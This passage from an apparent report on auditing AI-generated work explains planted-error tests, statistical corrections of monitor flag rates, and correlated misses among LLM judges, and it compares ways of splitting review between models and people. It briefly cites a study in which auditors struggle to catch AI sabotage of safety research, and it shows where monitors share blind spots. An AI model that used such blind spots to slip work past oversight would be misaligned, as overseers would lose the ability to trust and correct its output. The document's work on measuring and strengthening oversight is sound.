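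One experiment used letters, and the other used blurred discs as tumours and sharp-edged discs as harmless lumps. Chen and Howe report the odds that each measure was higher with catch trials than with double reading:

| Measure | Letters | Discs |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| False-alarm rate | 6 to 1 | Over 1,000 to 1 |
| Ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

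False alarms nearly tripled with the discs, to about 20%. Chen and Howe concluded that this rate would be too high for cancer screening and advised against a clinical trial.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Becker and colleagues compared using probes with having no help, while Chen and Howe compared catch trials with a second reader, who also catches errors. The tasks differed too. Being readier to say "yes" produces few false alarms when people have to tell a T from an L, which is easy once they look at it, but many when they have to pick out a blurred disc that is easy to confuse with its background.

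Becker and colleagues take the steady false-alarm rate as a sign that probes improved the students' ability to find targets, but this evidence is weak because false alarms were so rare. Under the bell-curve assumption, a lower threshold alone could raise the hit rate from 68.7% to 74.4% while raising false alarms only from 1% to about 1.6%, which would be easy to miss. The eye-tracking results support their view better. Chen and Howe's study had only seven pairs of first readers, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

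For the invented documents, it makes more sense to plant errors among the flagged documents than in the whole collection. If the reader checked all 100,000 documents, raising the share with an error to 25%, as in the first probe experiment, would take about 33,200 planted documents. Among the 1,089 flagged documents, it would take 243, which would add about 20 hours of reading.

At $10 a review, those 243 documents cost $2,430. If the reader's catch rate rose by 5.7 percentage points, as in the fourth probe experiment, the reader would stop about five more of the 90 flagged errors, saving roughly $25,000 at $5,000 each. If the reader also wrongly changed another 13% of the 999 sound documents, roughly the increase with the discs, those changes would cost about $2,600 at $20 each. Planting would pay for itself on these figures, but both percentages come from students looking at simple shapes.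 The result would be different in breast screening, where each false alarm means calling a healthy woman back for tests.

### Taking planted errors out again

A planted error can do as much harm as a real one if it escapes. A reader who catches 70% of 243 planted errors lets about 73 through, twice as many as the 37 real errors that remain in the invented example, so the organisation can't rely on its inspectors to remove them. It should plant errors only in copies, keep a list of those copies that neither the monitor nor the reader can see, and withdraw every copy on the list before release, whether or not its error was caught. It must also exclude these copies when it calculates the monitor's precision.

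Withdrawing a planted error at the end is not always enough. If someone plants a false diagnosis in a live patient record, a doctor or another AI system may use it within minutes. Airports avoid this problem because the projected bomb exists only on the screen, and Lin and colleagues never submitted their altered reviews to a conference. A dangerous command planted for a coding agent has to stay in an isolated test system.

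## Estimating the true error rate from a monitor's flags

A monitor that reads every document produces a flag rate with no extra work, but that rate can differ greatly from the true error rate. The invented monitor flags 1.089% of the documents, while only 0.1% contain a serious error, so its flag rate is almost eleven times the true error rate. When errors are common, the flag rate can instead be too low, because missed errors may outnumber false alarms. For the invented monitor, the two kinds of mistake are equally common at a prevalence of about 9%, where the flag rate equals the error rate.

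### Correcting the flag rate

Some flags are errors that the monitor caught and the rest are false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives

flag rate = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

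This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The numerator removes false alarms, and the denominator allows for both false alarms and missed errors. The denominator, known as *Youden's index* or J, is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that flags faulty and sound items at the same rate. When J is 0, no correction is possible because the flag rate would be the same whatever the true error rate.

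For the invented monitor, the calculation is 0.00089 ÷ 0.89, which gives back the true prevalence of 0.1%. But it only works if the assumed specificity is almost exactly right:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence | Estimated errors in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.100% | 100 |
| 80% | 99% | 0.113% | 113 |
| 90% | 99.05% | 0.156% | 156 |
| 90% | 98.95% | 0.044% | 44 |
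| 90% | 98.9% | −0.012% | −12 |

The estimate changes by 13 errors if the assumed sensitivity is off by 10 percentage points, but by 56 if the assumed specificity is off by only 0.05 points. A negative estimate is at least a visible warning, whereas an estimate of 0.044% looks plausible even if it is wrong. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, notes that a negative result is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity.

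Few validation sets are large enough to measure specificity this closely. If the monitor raises 10 false alarms on 1,000 sound documents, the 95% Wilson interval for its specificity runs from 98.2% to 99.5%, so the corrected estimate could be anything from zero to about 600 errors. With 100 false alarms on 10,000 sound documents, the range would still be zero to about 300, and checking those documents would take over 800 hours. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a study of statistical models that make this kind of correction, treats sensitivity as known in its simulations because specificity is the limiting factor at low prevalence.

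It is often better to read the flagged documents. If careful readers find 90 errors among the 1,089 flags, they have already separated the errors from the false alarms, and the calculation no longer needs the specificity:

prevalence = flag rate × precision ÷ sensitivity.

The earlier test with 300 planted errors gave an interval of 86% to 93% for the monitor's sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is in that interval, the documents contain between 97 and 105 errors. This range is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors are representative of real ones.

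### When a correction helps

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate of policy violations that its language model finds. Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the model's false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect.

By this rule, the invented monitor's flag rate badly needs correcting, since its false-alarm rate of 1% is 92% of its flag rate. But the correction is least reliable when the false-alarm rate is close to the flag rate. If the false-alarm rate is a tenth of the flag rate, misjudging it by 5% of its value changes the estimate by about half a percent. For the invented monitor, the same mistake changes the estimate by more than half. The rule is therefore most useful as an early warning to reduce false alarms or have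 people check the flags.

Pinterest measures its model's error rates on items from the same daily sample, because the model might make more mistakes on widely seen content than on a conveniently collected test set. It decides how many items to check based mainly on how many non-violating items it needs to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. When violations are rare, false alarms push up the measured violation rate, so Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect until experts have reviewed it.

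The correction doesn't help with the coffee-ordering agent's gate, which passed all 100 rounds in a batch where the analyst confirmed 23 defects. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a flag rate of zero makes the top of the fraction zero or negative, so the formula can never recover any defects. The gate did not use the judge's findings, so it would have passed every round even if all of them had contained such a defect. Its sensitivity to these defects was therefore effectively zero and its specificity 100%, which makes the bottom of the fraction zero too.

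If a sensitive monitor raises no flags, the error rate is probably low. For example, if a monitor with 90% sensitivity flagged none of 100 rounds, the rule of three would put its flag rate below about 3%, and the share of faulty rounds below about 3.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate the true error rate if a gate like theirs flagged 10% of the work. With a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100%, the true error rate would be between 29% and 56%. They offer this only as an illustration, because they had not measured specificity and had measured sensitivity on recurring patterns rather than individual turns. At a specificity of 90%, the same flags would all be false alarms and the estimate would be zero.

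### Using human labels to remove the bias

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the flag rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People check a random sample of the documents, and the gap between the monitor's flag rate and the true error rate in that sample provides an estimate of the monitor's bias. The estimate is then

prevalence = flag rate in the other documents − (flag rate in the sample − error rate in the sample).

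Suppose people read 3,000 of the invented documents and find a serious error in 3 of them, while the monitor flagged 33 of the same 3,000. The estimated bias is 1.1% − 0.1%, or 1 percentage point. Subtracting this from the flag rate of 1.089% gives 0.089%, close to the true error rate of 0.1%.

This method is right on average however bad the monitor is, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are correct. But a single estimate can be far off. A tuned version gives the monitor's flags a weight, λ:

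prevalence = error rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the other documents − flag rate in the sample).

The estimate is the plain version when λ is 1 and doesn't use the monitor when λ is 0. The tuned version uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, with large samples and yes-or-no verdicts, the tuned version is the most precise, followed by the plain version and then Rogan–Gladen. In simulations, the tuned version's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the plain version's. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned version's.

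They also used real data, in which people had chosen the better of two chatbots' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and the researchers used the human choices for a tenth of the comparisons, which was only 41 to 49 per set. The tuned version's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the plain version and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But the textbook formula would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide from those human choices alone, so judges this weak seem to have added nothing useful.

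The simulations covered prevalences from 10% to 90%, so they did not test rare errors. Applying the formulas to the invented documents gives the following standard errors, which show how far an estimate typically falls from the true number of errors, 100.

| Method | Documents people read | Standard error, in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 3,000 at random | about 210 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 3,000 at random | about 190 |
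| Human labels alone | 3,000 at random | about 58 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 3,000 at random | about 56 |
| Stratified sample | All 1,089 flagged and 1,911 unflagged | about 23 |

The plain version is much worse than ignoring the monitor, because the documents contain about ten false alarms for every error, and chance variation in the number of false alarms in the sample outweighs the number of errors. The tuned version avoids this by setting λ to about 0.08, so it hardly uses the monitor. The method in the last row uses the flags to choose which documents people read, which makes the estimate more than twice as precise for the same amount of reading. For rare errors, flags are therefore much more useful for choosing a sample than for adjusting the result afterwards.

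When human labels are scarce, another option is to rule out implausible error rates for the judge. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the judge's rates within limits calculated from the labelled data. This can introduce some bias while reducing noise. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence.

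### Reusing error rates on another AI system

Labelling a new sample for every AI system is expensive. With Rogan–Gladen, evaluators can measure a monitor's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for other systems, but the resulting estimates are reliable only if the monitor is equally accurate on every system. Prediction-powered inference generally needs labels from the system under study.

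*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts with shared error rates can make a wrong estimate worse. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Gemma 3 was ahead by 4.8 percentage points. When Mistral Large judged the answers, its uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 that excluded its true lead.

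The judge was much less able to tell right from wrong answers when they came from Gemma 3 (J = 0.09) than when they came from Qwen 2.5 (J = 0.38). Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before applying the same judge error rates to all of them, but a shared correction can mislead even when this check finds no clear difference. In mathematics, the difference in J could have been due to chance and the two models were nearly tied, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points.

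Measuring error rates separately for each system removes this source of bias but can make the estimate very imprecise. In Fiedler's biology test, the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions of an interactive test separately, which reduced the difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2. The interval, from −14.6 to 19.7, was too wide to show which condition scored higher.

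Sometimes researchers have to assume that error rates measured on one kind of data also hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automated judge to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper raised similar points. The judge's test set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the study assumed the same error rates for those pairs and called this "plausible but untested". It also measured specificity on only 94 pairs. The judge was right about 91 of them, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of about 1% to 9%.

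Changing the monitor takes less work to handle than changing the AI system that produces the work. The organisation can run a new monitor on documents people have already labelled, whereas a new AI system produces new kinds of documents that need new labels. Either change can have a large effect. On one Pinterest policy, the share of violations that Claude Opus 4.6 caught was 18 percentage points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and its false-alarm rate was 6 points lower. Dobi and colleagues therefore keep the model version fixed where they can and test every update against expert labels. When a policy changes, they periodically relabel older content to keep the rates comparable.

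### When accuracy depends on the work

Even an unchanged monitor can have different error rates on a new system's work. Suppose the invented monitor raises false alarms on 0.5% of short documents and 2% of long ones. If two thirds of the documents are short, its overall false-alarm rate is 1%. If a new version of the drafting AI writes equal numbers of each, the false-alarm rate rises to 1.25% and the flag rate to about 1.34%. Correcting the flag rate with the old specificity then gives a prevalence of serious errors of 0.38%, almost four times the true figure, which has not changed.

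Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, calculate this bias for judges of AI agents, whose accuracy can depend on the *trajectory*, the record of what an agent did. Rewritten for error rates, their formula is

bias = [prevalence × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (old specificity − new specificity)] ÷ old J.

In the example, the bias is 0.999 × 0.0025 ÷ 0.89, or 0.28 percentage points. If the monitor's sensitivity had halved instead, the estimate would have fallen to about 0.05%, and the drafting AI would have seemed to improve.

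Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges of web agents. In the shortest third of trajectories, the judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful ones, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and they note that it doesn't show that length alone caused the drop.

One solution is to correct each kind of work separately, but this requires labelled examples of every kind. Ameur and colleagues simulated trajectories of 48 kinds, defined by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new agent's work belonged to kinds with enough examples, and even with 4,800 labels, only 80% did.

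For work the labels don't cover, they recommend reporting a range. In their example, the labels cover 80% of an agent's work, and successes in that part make up 44.5% of all its attempts. The other 20% could all have failed or all have succeeded, so the success rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Assuming that the judge was as accurate on the uncovered work as on short trajectories gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the range.

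This range is valid but nearly useless for rare errors. If the labels left 20% of the invented documents uncovered, the prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.08% to 20.08%. Reading some of the uncovered documents can narrow the range a lot. If a random sample of 300 contained no errors, the rule of three would limit the error rate among uncovered documents to about 1%, lowering the top of the range to about 0.28%.

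Ameur and colleagues prefer to have people check a random sample of the new agent's own work. Their method extends prediction-powered inference to samples where some items are more likely to be selected, so auditors can concentrate on doubtful cases. In the simulation with 48 kinds, checking 12% of the work gave an average error of about 2 percentage points, whereas correcting each kind separately gave 19 points with 600 labels and 8 with 4,800. In another simulation, reusing one set of error rates never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts.

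These simulations are good evidence about the statistics but not about how much real judges vary in accuracy, and Ameur and colleagues say that tests with live judges are still needed. The simulations also measured success rates, not rare errors. Checking 12% of the invented documents would take 1,000 hours.

### Checking results as they come in

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a single look at the results. An organisation that audits continuously will want to look at them as they arrive, and each further look is another chance for the interval to miss the true error rate.

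A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, however many there are. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and calculated an interval after every item, up to 3,000 items. Ordinary intervals all contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for the confidence sequence, whose intervals were wider.

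The method works like a series of bets. To test whether the error rate could be 0.1%, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets half of it that the next document is sound, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 0.1%. Each sound document multiplies the gambler's money by 1.0005, and each faulty one roughly halves it. If the rate really is 0.1%, the gambler makes no profit on average, and a result called Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 1 in 20. An auditor can therefore rule out 0.1% as soon as the gambler has $20, whenever that happens. The confidence sequence contains all the rates that such bets have not yet ruled out. (The actual method averages bets of several sizes in both directions.)

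With this bet, the auditor needs about 6,000 documents without an error to rule out an error rate of 0.1%, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. In return, the auditor can check after each document whether the rate has been ruled out, and can continue after finding an error. Making up for an error takes about 1,400 more error-free documents.

The guarantee requires the true rate to stay the same throughout the audit, so it doesn't cover an AI system that changes partway through, although such changes are a common reason to audit continuously. The auditor has to start a new sequence after each update. If the drafting AI changed every month, reading 6,000 documents between updates would take 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time readers.

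## When two inspectors miss the same errors

An organisation that wants to miss fewer errors, not just count them better, can add a second inspector. Suppose the monitor and the human reader each check all 100,000 documents in the invented example without seeing each other's verdicts, and the organisation corrects any error that either finds. The monitor misses 10% of errors and the reader misses 30%. The number of errors left uncorrected depends on how often they miss the same ones.

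Their misses are *conditionally independent* if, given that a document contains an error, one inspector missing it doesn't change the probability that the other misses it too. The reader then misses 30% of the ten errors that the monitor missed, just as they miss 30% of all errors, and 3 of the 100 errors get past both. The definition considers only documents that contain an error because two competent inspectors will agree about most documents when most are sound, so we can learn almost nothing about shared misses from their overall agreement.

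If a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses,

share of errors both miss = a × b + ρ × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)].

For yes-or-no outcomes like these, statisticians call ρ the *phi coefficient*. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the inspectors miss exactly the same errors.

| Correlation between misses | Errors both miss, out of 100 | Errors at least one finds |
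|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 97.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 95.6 |
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 92.9 |
| 0.51 (the maximum) | 10.0 | 90.0 |

The monitor misses only ten errors, so the monitor and the reader can share at most ten misses, which limits the correlation to about 0.51. At that limit, the reader catches none of the errors the monitor misses. At a correlation of 0.3, the reader catches about three of the ten, compared with seven at zero correlation.

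When the reader sees only the flagged documents, correlation instead increases the number of errors caught. The monitor's ten misses get through regardless of the correlation. But if the reader's 70% is an average over all errors, a correlation of 0.3 raises the number they catch from 63 to about 67 of the 90 flagged errors, because the errors that the monitor finds are also easier for the reader.

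### Why misses coincide

Two inspectors can miss the same errors without influencing each other, because some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors are hard, and the monitor misses 42% of these and the reader 82%. Of the other 80, the monitor misses 2% and the reader 17%. Overall, the monitor still misses 10% and the reader 30%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, about 7 of the 100 errors get past both of them, and nearly all of those are hard ones.

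Shared training data can give two language models the same false belief, such as an outdated drug dose. Shared instructions can leave the same gap, as when Kezendirane's hand-written rules and better model both let through a trick that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. A monitor and a reader can also lack the same evidence. If neither has the new price list, both will pass a document with the old prices. Showing the reader the monitor's verdict also makes the two more likely to miss the same errors, since people look less carefully at what a monitor has passed.

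### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After all 27 had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them on the same million random inputs and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

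Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. By chance, the two would be expected to share less than one failure. A second Virginia program shared 325 failures with the same Irvine program, about 150 times as many as expected by chance, although the correlation between their failures was only about 0.22. When failures are very rare, even a modest correlation can make shared failures many times more common than chance would.

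The shared mistakes were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not an unclear specification. When asked which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

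Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and its designers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A recent repeat with AI programmers, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), supports the original result. The researchers gave the same specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 language models, and obtained 48 programs, written in three programming languages, that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

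Using a different company's agent helped only a little. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Among the other 21, 55% of pairs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system. The most common mistake was calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. But much of the benefit came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for a single program is about 173. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three share.

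### Language models that err together

When two language models both answer a question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies.

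These percentages can't be used directly in the formula for joint misses, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err, not how often both err. Where the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer would also be counted as making the same error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared how often pairs of models agreed to how often independent models of the same accuracy would. Across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, again including models from different developers. They also found that LLM judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. A monitor can therefore share a blind spot with the AI that drafted the work, as well as with another monitor.

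In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine newer models from seven families. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference standard was the majority verdict of 100 people on each pair. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

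Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation],

where k is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, this is about 2.2. Adding more judges like these could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best single judge 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

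Kohli attributes only about 7% of that shortfall to some pairs being harder than others. But this estimate measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, and something else may confuse language models. The test also includes many pairs chosen because people were divided on them. If 51 of 100 people choose one answer, a judge that chooses another has hardly made an error, so correlations on clear-cut errors could differ.

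Two papers from September 2026 found that automated judges tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges also tend to share errors with decision models, a different kind of automated judge. It lists possible reasons, including shared training, overly literal reading, conventions that the rubric never states, and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not distinguish among them.

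These correlations cover all wrong verdicts, so they are only a rough guide to misses. If they applied to misses, two monitors that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 2.9% of errors at a correlation of 0.21 and 4.5% at 0.39, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Letting a minority of judges reject an item, as in *Beyond Consensus*, catches more errors than a majority vote, but no voting rule can catch an error that every judge misses.

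### How often reviewers raise the same points

Yes-or-no verdicts leave little room for inspectors to differ, but reviewers of a scientific paper can criticise hundreds of different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured how often reviewers make the same criticisms. It compared the published human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. It counted two criticisms as a match if they made the same point about the same part of the paper.

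When the researchers paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each criticism from another, about 21% of the pairs matched. For two human reviewers, about 3% did. That sevenfold gap exaggerates the difference because the AI reviews were shorter, with about four criticisms each, compared with about nine in the human reviews. If each criticism can match only one other, at most 25% of pairs can match between two four-criticism reviews, and at most 11% between two nine-criticism reviews. Relative to those limits, the AI reviewers overlapped about three times as much as the humans. The human figure is also uncertain because it is about as small as the false-alarm rate of the LLM judge that did the matching.

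A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's points, almost the same as the 26% that another human raised. If the three AI reviewers had missed points independently, together they would have raised about 61%. They raised 46%, which is what two independent reviewers would be expected to raise.

An AI reviewer and a human therefore seem to complement each other better than two AI reviewers do. About 26% of the AI reviewers' points appeared in no human review, and experts judged 82% of those correct. But reviewers may have noticed faults they didn't mention, because they could choose what to include and the AI reviewers could make at most five points.

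### Estimating hidden errors from the overlap

If two inspectors work independently, we can use the overlap between the errors they find to estimate how many they both missed. This is *capture-recapture*, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

In the invented example, the monitor finds 90 errors and the reader finds 70, with 63 in common. The reader found 63 of the monitor's 90, or 70%. If the reader also finds 70% of all errors, their 70 finds imply a total of 100. In general,

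estimated total = monitor's finds × reader's finds ÷ shared finds.

Between them, the inspectors found 90 + 70 − 63 = 97 different errors, so the estimate correctly implies that three remain.

Unlike a random sample of unflagged documents, this requires no extra reading once both inspectors have finished. But it assumes independent misses, and correlated misses make it too optimistic:

| Misses | Shared finds | Estimated total | Errors that seem to remain | Errors that do remain |
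|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63 | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 67 | 94 | 1 | 7 |
| Correlation of 0.51 | 70 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| No misses in common | 60 | 105 | 5 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.3 raises the overlap from 63 to about 67. The reader then seems to catch 75% of errors instead of 70%, so the estimated total falls to about 94. Since the inspectors found 93 different errors, only one seems to remain, when seven do. The estimate looks most reassuring in the third row, where the second inspector found no new errors. If the inspectors complement each other perfectly, as in the last row, the estimate is five errors too high.

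The two inspectors' lists of finds aren't enough to determine which row applies. They show how many errors both inspectors found and how many only one found, but not how many both missed, so they are consistent with any permissible correlation. A third inspector helps a little, because the organisation can check whether the first two tend to miss the same errors among those the third found, but errors that all three miss remain undetected. When misses are likely to be positively correlated, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

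The method also requires someone to confirm that each find is a real error and to decide when two finds are the same. If both inspectors report the same false alarm, it counts as a shared find. If they describe one error differently and nobody notices, the measured overlap is too small and the estimated total is too large.

### Making the second inspector different

The value of an additional inspector depends on the share it catches of the errors that the others miss. Suppose that seven out of 100 errors get past both the monitor and the reader, and five of those seven are wrong totals. A short program that only checks addition would catch those five, even if wrong totals make up just 8% of all errors. A second language model with 90% sensitivity would miss ten of the 100 errors, and if six of those ten are among the seven, it would catch only one of the seven.

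Adding more inspectors of the same kind has limits, even when the inspectors are people. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), pooling three to six people's audits of each project raised the average identification score from 22% to 47%.

Switching to another model family is the easiest change and probably the weakest. In Kim and colleagues' data, with accuracy held constant, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Kohli's nine judges already came from seven families. A different family can remove a quirk of one company's training, but it can't fill a gap in the instructions or the evidence.

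**Other evidence** helps when both inspectors lack the same fact. With Xu's privacy leaks, a second monitor can help if it receives a second run as well as the conversation, but not if it reads only the conversation. For clinic notes, one inspector could compare the note with the transcript and another could compare it with the patient's earlier records. The transcript would reveal an allergy that the patient mentioned but the note left out, and the records might reveal one that the patient forgot to mention.

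Two monitors can be asked **different questions** so that they look for different errors. One could check whether each statement in a clinic note is true, and another could list the facts that belong in the note and check that each is there. The first would tend to miss omissions and the second invented details, so their misses should overlap less. Fox and colleagues tested the second approach but did not measure how much its misses overlapped with those of an ordinary judge. If the same model did both checks, any false information it had learned would affect both.

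**A deterministic check**, a program that applies fixed rules, doesn't process text the way a language model does. It can confirm that totals add up, that a dose is within the permitted range or that a cited document exists. In Xu's and Kezendirane's experiments, such programs did better than the language models on the errors they were written for. But if the same person writes the rules and the monitor's prompt, both may omit the same thing.

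There is little direct evidence on how much each of these changes reduces the correlation, so an organisation has to measure it on its own work, but ordinary work contains too few joint misses for that. In the invented documents, for example, we would expect only three joint misses in 100,000 if the inspectors' misses were independent. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, makes a similar point about software that must almost never fail: no feasible experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently.

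Planting errors makes the measurement practical, at least for the kinds of error planted. When both inspectors check the same 300 planted errors, about 9 should get past both of them if their misses are independent and about 21 if the correlation is 0.3, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify mistakes the judges share, and choosing the voting rule on those examples before applying it to new work.

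## Dividing inspection between people and models

Having a person read all the invented documents as a second inspector would take over 8,300 hours. An organisation can avoid most of that work by using the monitor's results to choose what people read, but this usually stops fewer errors. The table compares four ways of dividing the work, assuming that a reader spends five minutes on each document and catches 70% of errors, and that the monitor and the readers miss errors independently.

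| Arrangement | Errors stopped, out of 100 | Documents people read | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read only the flagged documents | 63 | 1,089 | 91 |
| People read everything without seeing the monitor's verdicts | Up to 97 | 100,000 | 8,333 |
| People read the flagged documents and 3,000 others chosen at random | 63 | 4,089 | 341 |
| The monitor's score determines whether no one, one person or two people read a document | 88 | 5,089 | 515 |

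When people read only the flagged documents, the process stops an error only if the monitor flags it and the reader then recognises it. The two rates therefore multiply:

end-to-end sensitivity = monitor's sensitivity × reader's catch rate on flagged errors.

If the monitor flags 90% of errors and the reader catches 70% of those, together they catch 63%. A perfect monitor would raise this only to 70%, because the reader would still miss 30% of the errors. Raising the reader's catch rate to 80% would help slightly more, bringing the total to 72% with the existing monitor. An organisation has to measure the reader's catch rate on flagged documents, where it could be higher than 70% because errors are more common, or lower if the reader has grown used to dismissing false alarms.

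Reading everything stops 97 errors only if the organisation corrects every error that either inspector finds. But the monitor also raises 999 false alarms, so somebody has to decide on the 1,026 documents that the monitor flagged and the reader passed, which contain 27 errors. If a second person reads those documents and also catches 70% of the errors, the process stops 89 errors instead of 97. Both figures would be lower if the inspectors tended to miss the same errors.

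A random audit of 3,000 unflagged documents would contain only 0.3 of the monitor's misses on average, so it would stop almost no extra errors. Its purpose is to show when the monitor has begun to miss many more errors. If a policy change led the monitor to miss another 500 errors, the audit would contain about 15 of its misses, and the reader would find about 11 of them. The required audit size depends on the claim the audit must support.

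In the last arrangement, two people read each flagged document, one person reads each of the 4,000 unflagged documents with the highest scores, and nobody reads the rest. Two independent readers catch 91% of errors, so they catch 82 of the 90 errors in flagged documents. If 8 of the 10 errors the monitor missed are among the 4,000, the single reader catches about six more.

Rereading the flagged documents stops one more error for every 58 documents read. Reading the 4,000 stops one for about every 710, and reading the remaining 94,911 would stop one for about every 68,000. Real readers tend to miss the same errors, so rereading would stop fewer than the first figure suggests. But even if the second reader caught only a tenth of the errors the first had missed, rereading the flagged documents would still stop more errors per hour than reading the 4,000.

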